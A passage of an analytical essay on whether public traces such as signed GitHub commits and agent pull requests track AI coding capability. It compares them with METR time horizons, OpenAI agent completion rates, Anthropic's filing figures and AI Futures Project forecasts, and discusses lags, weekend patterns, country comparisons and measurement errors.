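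Such discrepancies are common because GitHub's search returns approximate totals for large queries. The index's makers ran the same search twice within seconds and got 9.5 million results, then 11 million. Amplifying's *Methodology* warns that counts based on signatures can vary by 30–40% between runs. Even if the true number for late November was 40% higher than 3.8 million, Claude Code's share would be at most 9.2%, unless public commits have fallen since March.

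The forecast will almost certainly be wrong about signed public commits, though it runs until the end of December. To reach 20% of even the March total, Claude Code would need about 11.6 million signed commits a week. The S-curve would have needed about 143 million by late November. Unsigned work could put Claude Code's true share above 20%, but the 4% that SemiAnalysis started from was presumably also based on signed commits.

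The forecast was about commits, so pull request shares close to 20% don't make it a success. Amplifying's *claude code* (2026) reports Claude Code's mark on 20.7% of pull requests in samples up to 8 November. The mark was on 17.5% of all public pull requests created on one day at the end of that month.

The flu researchers' test is useful here too. If the November count is right, a March prediction that the share would stay at 4.5% would be off by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the SemiAnalysis forecast would be off by at least 13. With the October count, the SemiAnalysis forecast is more accurate than the no-change prediction only if public commits have grown by less than about 60% since March.

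### What forecasters use instead

Forecasts of AI capability rely mostly on tests and on what companies report about their own work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon on its mainly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

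OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed their assigned research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

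During 2026, these measures and the public traces grew at very different rates:

| Measure | Spring 2026 | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | — | — | Nearly fivefold in eight months, at the reported rate |
| OpenAI's completion rate | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Twofold |
| GitHub pull requests drafted by detectable agents | 17% (March) | Over 40% (September) | More than twofold |
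| Claude Code's weekly public commits | 2.6 million (March) | 3.8 million (November) | 1.5-fold |
| Signed share in Nesbitt's projects | Just over 5% (March) | 5.3% (July) | Almost none |

The tests and OpenAI's figures show that AI progress in software continued in the spring, but someone who followed only the last two rows could have concluded that it had stalled.

OpenAI's rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If they give agents harder work as they come to trust them, the rate could stay flat even as the agents improve. Unlike much real work, METR's tasks have clear answers, but METR says models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

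Anthropic's 90% figure is near its ceiling, so it can't show much further progress. The two numbers in the filing illustrate this. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024 and total output were 45 times as high, handwritten code would make up about 2% of the total and Claude's code 98%. With the amount of handwritten code unchanged, total output has to grow fivefold for Claude's share to rise from 90% to 98%.

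The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives company evidence a lot of weight. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Public commits can't confirm that estimate, because the work happens in private repositories and produces a better model rather than more commits. A plateau in public signatures is therefore weak evidence against the new forecast.

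### Do traces lead or lag capability?

Public traces mostly lag behind capability, because a company usually has to train a model, release it and persuade people to use it before their work with it leaves a public record. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and seven months later only 0.65% of public commits carried Claude Code's signature. OpenAI published its mathematics papers before it released the model, but still after the model had acquired the capability.

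The lag is much shorter when people already use a tool and its maker improves the model behind it. AI-written Python jumped after new models came out, and Claude Code's signatures rose in the month after two releases, which suggests that a better model can change public activity within weeks. In these cases, traces roughly reflect what the public can currently use, though the lab may have had the capability for months.

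The lag also differs between groups of people. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying in December 2025 that the tool had written all the code he had landed in the previous thirty days, a total of 259 pull requests and 497 commits. Nine months later, Claude wrote over 90% of the code at his company, but the signed share in public projects was still small. An analyst looking for early signs of how ordinary programmers will work may learn more from a few heavy users than from GitHub's average, but these users are unusual, and others may never work the same way.

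Traces can show changes in use before other records do. Changes in commits are visible within days, whereas annual surveys and financial reports take months. Google Flu Trends had the same advantage, since it was meant to estimate current flu cases before the CDC published its figures, not to predict future ones.

### Where traces add information

Traces are most useful for questions that capability tests don't address, such as when people adopted a tool. A benchmark score can show that a model was good enough in February, but not whether anybody used it in March. Daily counts of traces can show use, provided the tool's labeling didn't change. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month through the spring. According to Amplifying, the increase followed a change in how Cursor labels its work. Dating Cursor's adoption by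 its signatures would therefore put it far too late.

Daily counts also give some indication of who uses a tool. From May to October, the Copilot agent's pull requests fell by 22.1% at weekends, as one would expect if people used it at work, while Claude Code's rose by 1.3%. Across all the agents that Amplifying tracks, the weekend drop was only 2.1%, which is better evidence against its conclusion that agents are mostly a workday tool than for it. Hobbyists may account for much of the weekend activity, or agents may keep running on a schedule.

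Activity traces can also be used to compare countries, whereas neither METR's tests nor companies' internal figures show where people use AI. GitHub reports that contributions from developers in one economy to public projects in another grew by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Comparisons can be more reliable than the levels. If programmers in two countries sign the same fraction of their AI-assisted work, the ratio of the signed shares is correct even though both shares understate AI use.

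Small samples can spoil this advantage. To estimate where agents' users live, Amplifying relies on the minority who publish a location. Between its November and December editions, the estimated American share of Devin's users fell from 23.8% to 19.8%, and India's share of users of Google's agent Jules rose from 12.4% to 17%. Real use seldom moves between countries that quickly, so an analyst should average several months of data before ranking countries.

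Traces can also test what companies say, but signed work gives only a lower bound on use. It can disprove a claim that few people use a tool, but not a claim that use is very high, because the rest may be unsigned or private. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. After the deadline, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. The grade was probably right, but signatures alone couldn't have justified it. Even in March 2026, all AI coding tools together had signed only about 5% of public commits, and people or unmarked tools could have written the other 95%. An estimate that also covers unmarked code, like the one for Python functions, is a better test of such claims.

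A sudden fall in a trace needs even more care. In Amplifying's December edition, the Copilot agent had 170 pull requests in the latest week, down from about 12,000 four weeks earlier, and Jules had 9, down from about 23,000. Amplifying classes both series as exact and attributes Copilot's decline to lower use. But two rival companies are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month. A broken search or a change in how the agents identify themselves would explain both falls, and an investor should rule out these causes before concluding that either product has failed.
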